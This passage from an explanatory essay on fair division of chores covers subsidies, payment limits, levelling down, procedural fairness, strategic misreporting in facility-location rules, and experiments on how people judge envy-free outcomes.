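If the allocation is fixed, the money should at least not create new envy. In the three-agent example, the full subsidies are 6, 5 and 0. If only 3 is available, giving it all to agent 2, who has the largest envy, would raise agent 1's envy of agent 2 from 1 to 4. Klein-Elmalem and colleagues instead give money to whoever has the longest path, adding others once their paths are equally long. Agent 1 receives the first unit, and agents 1 and 2 then split the other two. Both still envy agent 3, but nobody envies anyone who received money. The method works for any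 budget and any allocation where large enough payments could remove all envy.

Transfers can also fail because somebody can't afford them. *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments* (Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a payment limit. For a fixed allocation, a linear program shows whether transfers within those limits can remove the envy. If Ben can pay only 3, he can't compensate Ana for doing everything, but he can do y himself and pay her 2.

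If the allocation is not fixed in advance, transfers can always remove envy over goods when each agent can pay up to 1 − 1/n times the value of its favourite good. A similar result for chores follows from the subsidy limit of one unit per agent, because after the average subsidy is subtracted from each agent's subsidy, nobody pays more than 1 − 1/n units. With whole-number values and many agents, the problem is NP-hard if each agent's payment limit is only 1 below the value of its favourite good.

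### Objections to payments

Payments may be unwelcome even when there is enough money. The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) notes that arbitrary payments often go against the purpose of a fair-division problem. Members of a family or a hospital team may think they should all share an obligation, and object if one of them can pay to avoid it.

A more basic problem is that the same sum can matter much more to one person than to another. Suppose the figures in Ana and Ben's table are hours. Ana is well off and would pay 20 euros to avoid an hour's work, while Ben is poor and would work an hour for 2 euros. In euros, all the chores cost Ana 200 and Ben 40. The cheapest allocation now gives everything to Ben, although he takes 20 hours to do work that Ana could do in 10. If Ana paid him only 20 euros, neither would envy the other. If Ana did everything, no payment could remove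 the envy, because she would need at least 200 euros more than Ben, and he would envy her if she received over 40 more. The method treats Ben's need for money as if it made the work less of a burden to him.

The value of an extra euro also tends to fall as people get richer. *Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Fair Rent Division* (2018) handles rent division for some preferences of this kind. But when agents with such preferences can receive several items, envy-freeness and Pareto optimality may be incompatible no matter how much money is available. Halpern and Shah attribute that result to a 2002 paper by Marc Meertens and colleagues.

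If payments aren't possible, a lottery can sometimes help. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via Subsidies* (2026) cites a proof that, for additive goods, there is always a lottery in which nobody prefers another agent's chances and every possible result is EF1. For a single chore such as z, Ana and Ben could toss a coin. Neither would envy the other before the toss, but the loser would envy the winner afterwards. If Ana did z and Ben paid her between 2 and 4, neither would envy the other at any point.

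## Checking whether a low-envy allocation is fair

An allocation with zero envy may still burden people more than necessary or rest on false figures, so a planner needs to check for both problems before calling it fair.

### Waste and levelling down

Suppose two colleagues can divide their work so that one works 2 hours and the other 8, or so that each works 9. Choosing the second option reduces the cost disparity from 6 to 0, but both people work longer. A measure based only on gaps can therefore favour a change that makes people worse off and helps nobody, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (2025) also shows that when a group votes on a series of shared burdens, requiring equal costs can multiply the total cost by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of agents.

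Own-cost envy avoids levelling down when there are two agents with additive costs. An agent is envious only if it bears more than half of its own total cost, so any allocation that ends its envy leaves it better off. This guarantee does not extend to three agents. In one of Caragiannis and colleagues' examples, ending an envy of 1 added 100 to another agent's cost and made nobody better off.

Even with two agents, an envy-free allocation can be wasteful:

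| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 | Chore 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If agent 1 does chores 1 and 3 and agent 2 does chores 2 and 4, each bears a cost of 4 and would also bear 4 doing the other's chores. If agent 1 does chores 1 and 2 instead, and agent 2 does chores 3 and 4, each bears only 2. Neither allocation causes envy, so both get the same envy score, although the first has twice the total cost of the second.

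Requiring Pareto optimality rules out the wasteful choice in both examples. To test an existing allocation, a planner can minimise total cost without raising any agent's cost. If the total falls, the original allocation was wasteful and the new one is better. With two agents and additive costs, the new allocation is still envy-free if the old one was, but with more agents the planner has to check for envy again. Pareto optimality isn't always compatible with EFX, and a planner who can't have both may prefer to cap total cost.

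An envy score can also get worse when nobody's burden has changed. *Learning-Augmented Facility Location Mechanisms for Envy Ratio* (2025) considers a facility halfway between the two outermost residents of a road. If newcomers settle next to it, nobody travels further, but the outermost residents envy the newcomers. The paper counts this sensitivity to the best-off person as an advantage, but someone who cares only about how far people travel would see it as a defect.

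### Unequal outcomes without envy

If people divide rooms and a fixed rent without envy, the result is always Pareto-optimal, but it can still be very unequal. *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three tenants and a rent of 3 dollars. Each tenant values a different room at 3 dollars and the other two rooms at nothing. If one tenant pays the whole rent and the others live free, nobody is envious, because the free rooms are worth nothing to the tenant who pays.

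The same problem arises with Ana and Ben. If Ben pays Ana 10 to do all the chores, she bears no net cost and he bears 10, although a payment of 5 would split the cost equally.

Spliddit's rule remedies this by choosing the envy-free outcome that is best for the worst-off person. Gal and colleagues proved that in rent division this outcome also has the smallest gap in utility between the best-off and worst-off tenants of any envy-free outcome. They compared the rule's choice with an arbitrary envy-free outcome on about 1,300 real problems with two to four tenants. On average, the rule narrowed the gap by 9% of the rent and raised the lowest utility by 4% of the rent.

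### Procedure, desert and history

Holcombe (1997), in *Absence of envy does not imply fairness*, argues that an outcome is fair only if a fair procedure produced it. In his example, Tuesday divides some bananas and coconuts into two bundles and Caruso chooses one. Tuesday prefers bananas and knows that Caruso loves coconuts, so she makes one bundle with many coconuts and just enough fruit overall for Caruso to like it as much as half of each fruit. He takes it, and she keeps most of the bananas. Neither envies the other, but Tuesday has taken the whole gain from their different tastes. Caruso could have done the same to her if he had divided the fruit.

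Ana and Ben can do this with chores and money. If Ana sets the terms, she can let Ben choose between paying her just under 10 to do all the chores and doing them all himself for the same payment. He chooses to pay, and her net cost is almost zero. If Ben sets the terms, he can offer Ana just over 5 to do all the chores, and she still prefers that to paying him the same amount to do them. Setting the terms is therefore worth about 5 to either of them, although neither envies the other in either outcome.

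Berliant, Dunz and Thomson reply in *On the Fairness Literature* that economists have known about the divider's advantage since the 1970s, and that it comes from the procedure, not the envy test. If two people swap names, a fair rule should swap their results too. Divide-and-choose fails this requirement because the result depends on who divides, whereas the no-envy condition treats everyone alike. Drawing lots for the role of divider would give both people the same chance of the advantage, and a symmetric rule for choosing the payment would remove it.

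They also point to other criteria, chiefly egalitarian equivalence, which requires a single reference bundle that every agent finds exactly as good as its own share. If Ben pays Ana 6⅔ to do everything, she bears 3⅓ and he bears 6⅔. The reference bundle is then a third of every chore, which each of them would find as burdensome as their own share.

In a reply also called *Absence of Envy Does Not Imply Fairness*, Holcombe notes that his critics never dispute the claim in his title. He is right about that, and the claim is enough to show that a planner shouldn't stop checking for fairness once the envy score is zero.

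Holcombe also objects that some people deserve more than others, for example because they work harder, so a fair allocation may leave the less deserving envious. Weighting the agents deals with this if everyone agrees on the weights. A more ambitious answer is to compare people's work and rewards together. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin took this approach in a 1981 essay on equality of resources. According to the *Editors' Note* to Hal Varian's assessment of that ideal, it relies heavily on envy-free allocation.

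Dworkin imagines shipwrecked people who bid for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells, so that nobody ends up preferring someone else's purchases to their own. Some later grow richer by working harder. Dworkin accepts this inequality as long as nobody would prefer the richer person's work and wealth, taken together over the whole period, to their own.

Unequal talent is harder to deal with. A Cato Journal review of William Baumol's book *Superfairness* observes that people who don't prefer another's take-home pay may still prefer that person's wage rate. Ben doesn't want Ana's chores in their envy-free allocation, but he might well want her speed. If he had her costs, his two chores would cost him 5 instead of 9. Comparing bundles doesn't reveal this disadvantage, because abilities aren't part of the bundles. Dworkin did consider unequal talents unfair and proposed compensation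 modelled on insurance.

Past chores also affect whether an allocation is fair. Suppose Ana did all four chores last week. If she does w and z this week and Ben does x and y, neither envies the other for this week alone. Over both weeks, however, Ana bears a cost of 15 and would have borne 5 in Ben's place. If Ben instead does everything this week, he has the highest possible envy for the week, but over both weeks neither envies the other. Including past chores in the bundles, at least as far back as the agents consider relevant, corrects the problem.

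Yamashige (1995), in *Fairness in Markets and Government Policies*, counts envy only towards people who started with the same or less. Market outcomes always pass this weaker test. The test ignores any envy towards people who started with more, so it is convincing only if the starting positions were fair.

Holcombe also objects that a lottery may look fair beforehand but not once somebody has lost. Allowing only EF1 results reduces the problem. Hosseini and colleagues proved in their 2026 work on envy and equality that two agents with scaled costs always have an envy-free lottery over EF1 results with equal expected costs. Ana and Ben could toss a coin to decide who does w and z and who does x and y. Each would expect to bear half of their own total, and Ben's envy would be at most 2.

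Some economists defend the envy test on other grounds. Kolm (1996), in *Playing Fair with Fairness*, argues that its importance comes from equal liberty, because people who can all choose from the same options have no reason to prefer another person's choice. Maniquet and Fleurbaey (1997), in *Implementability and Horizontal Equity Imply No-Envy*, derive the test from the requirements that people in the same position fare equally well and that the rule can work when the organiser doesn't know people's preferences.

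### False reports

A planner who doesn't know people's costs has to ask for them, and people may lie to get less work. Suppose the planner chooses the EF1 allocation with the lowest total cost. If Ana is honest, she does w, x and z at a cost of 7. If she triples all her figures, she gets only w and x, so her cost falls to 3, while Ben's rises from 5 to 13 and the true total rises from 12 to 16. The new allocation is EF1 under both her true and her false costs, so checking for EF1 doesn't expose the lie. Scaling the reported costs would prevent this lie, but not more selective ones.

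*Facility Location with Minimax Envy* (Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and Tang, 2016) studies how far low envy conflicts with honest reporting. A planner asks residents where they live on a road, then chooses where on it to build a facility such as a library. Envy is the difference between two residents' distances from the library, divided by the distance between the outermost residents. This makes it a form of cost disparity, with a maximum of 1.

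Building a library halfway between the outermost residents minimises the largest envy but rewards lying. With residents at kilometres 0 and 10, the library goes to kilometre 5. If the resident at 10 claims to live at 20, the library goes to kilometre 10, next to their home.

A rule is truthful if nobody can gain by lying. One such rule is to build at the leftmost reported home, because a lie can only leave the library where it is or move it further from the liar. But the resident at 10 then has an envy of 1. Cai and colleagues proved that every truthful rule that doesn't use chance produces an envy of 1 in the worst case.

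Choosing the site partly at random can bring expected envy as close to the minimum as desired. In one version of the rule, the library goes to the midpoint with a probability of 90%. Otherwise it goes far outside the town, with a 5% chance on each side, four times as far from the nearest reported home as the outermost reports are from each other. If the outermost reports are at kilometres 0 and 10, the possible sites are kilometres 5, −40 and 50. If the resident at 10 claims to live at 20, the sites become 10, −80 and 100. The lie moves the midpoint closer to the resident, which cuts their expected distance by 4.5 kilometres, but it also moves the distant sites further away, which adds 4.5 kilometres, so the resident gains nothing by lying.

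This rule reduces the expected envy to 0.1, but it raises each resident's expected distance from 5 kilometres to 9. Reducing the envy further brings the expected distance closer to 10. The planner could instead toss a coin to decide whose home gets the library. This also gives the residents no reason to lie and keeps the expected distance at 5, but one resident always has an envy of 1. The planner can therefore combine low envy with honest reports here only by making everybody worse off on average.

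A planner can't risk building a library 40 kilometres out of town. If the library has to stay on a fixed stretch of road, the worst-case expected envy under the best truthful rule is between 1/3 and 1/2 above the minimum.

A simpler rule scores well when envy is measured as a ratio. *Facility Location Game with Envy Ratio* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a resident's utility as the length of the road minus the distance to the facility, and divides the highest utility by the lowest. Building at the centre of the road, whatever the residents say, keeps this ratio at 2 or less, and no deterministic truthful rule has a better worst-case guarantee. But if everybody lives at one end of the road, the ratio is 1, the best possible, even though they all have to travel half the road's length.

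How much people lie about their costs in practice is unclear. According to Hosseini and colleagues' work on perceived fairness, several experiments found that strategic behaviour destroyed the envy-freeness a procedure would otherwise have guaranteed. Gal and colleagues think that manipulation matters little on Spliddit, because most users don't know the algorithm and would need to guess their housemates' figures accurately. This reasoning applies less to coworkers who divide the same tasks every month and can learn which false reports help them. Their manager could use timesheets or independent estimates instead of reported costs.

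### What people judge to be fair

Herreiner and Puppe (2009), in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, tested whether people care about envy in the technical sense. Their 204 participants, mostly students in Bonn, bargained anonymously by computer. Pairs had ten minutes to divide four objects, and groups of three had twelve minutes to divide three objects and some money. Each participant was given different values for the objects, and the experimenters converted these values into real money at the end. A pair or group that failed to agree got nothing for that round.

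These are the percentages of agreements with each property:

| | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | 85 | 92 |
| Smallest possible gap in payoffs | 70 | 70 |
| Envy-free | 51 | 31 |
| Envy-free and Pareto-optimal | 39 | 27 |

(The envy-free figures for groups of three include cases in which the money only reduced envy.)

Herreiner and Puppe compared six division problems for pairs to separate the effect of envy from that of inequality. Each problem had two prominent Pareto-optimal divisions, one with a payoff gap of 1 and the other with a gap of 17. In three of the problems, only the more unequal division was envy-free. Of the 70 pairs that reached agreement, 62 chose the nearly equal division and 4 chose the envy-free one. In the other three problems, the nearly equal division was also the envy-free one, and 66 of 70 pairs chose it. The difference between 62 and 66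 is small but statistically significant (p = 0.0423). Envy-freeness therefore had some influence, but much less than equality.

The groups of three behaved similarly. In one problem, one assignment of the objects gave the three people payoffs of 45, 40 and 45, with 8 units of money left to share. The third person envied the first, because the first person's object would have been worth 50 to the third. Half of the 16 groups used the money to bring everyone to 46, and none used it to end the envy. Envy mattered more when the group had to give all the money to one person and couldn't use it to equalise payoffs.

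Herreiner and Puppe conclude that envy-freeness is a secondary criterion, which people use when efficiency and equality don't settle the choice. They also suspect that laboratory experiments encourage comparisons between people, since participants could usually see everyone's payoffs in the same currency. Outside the laboratory, people may not know what a task costs a colleague, so envy may matter more.

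The participants rarely levelled down. Groups of three could have thrown money away in 66 of the agreements, but did so in only 4. Outside judges, who lose nothing themselves, may be more willing to waste things. In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007), economics and law students answered a questionnaire about how to divide goods among other people. Hosseini and Khanna used these answers as a human benchmark in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that 43.8% of them were envy-free. Respondents often put equality before envy-freeness, but they discarded a good of low value when giving it to somebody would have created envy.

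Gal and colleagues studied real preferences by asking Spliddit users to judge two ways of splitting their own rent. They invited 344 users, and 46 took part for 10 dollars each. Both splits were envy-free, but one was arbitrary and the other was best for the worst-off tenant. To protect privacy, the researchers changed the other tenants' names and altered their values by up to 15%. In one case, the arbitrary split gave the three tenants utilities of 21, 186 and 825 dollars, and the tenant with 21 dollars wrote, "It looks like I am overpaying." The other split gave each tenant 344 dollars.

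Participants rated their own result and the results for the others on a scale from 1 to 5. On both questions, they rated the split that was best for the worst-off tenant significantly higher than the other split (p < 0.04). The study shows that people prefer the more equal of two envy-free outcomes. It doesn't show whether they would accept envy for the sake of equality, because both splits were envy-free.

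The pirate experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, with 150 participants, suggests that the wording of the question matters. When they asked whether participants wanted to swap bundles with another pirate, envy-free allocations did significantly better than proportional ones. When they asked whether a share was acceptable, they found no significant difference. This makes sense, since wanting to swap means envying the other pirate. They collected these answers in spring 2024, and *Fair Like Us?* (2026) still uses them as its human benchmark for auditing language models.

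These experiments used goods, but they suggest that a planner shouldn't expect agents to accept an allocation just because its envy score is low. Giving them a say may help. Hosseini and colleagues cite research in which people considered divisions fairer when they came from a discussion instead of an algorithm. Letting people change a computed allocation also made it seem fairer, but explaining it did not. Such changes can also reduce waste. In the four-chore example, the two agents with mixed bundles could each halve their cost by exchanging chore 3 for chore 2.
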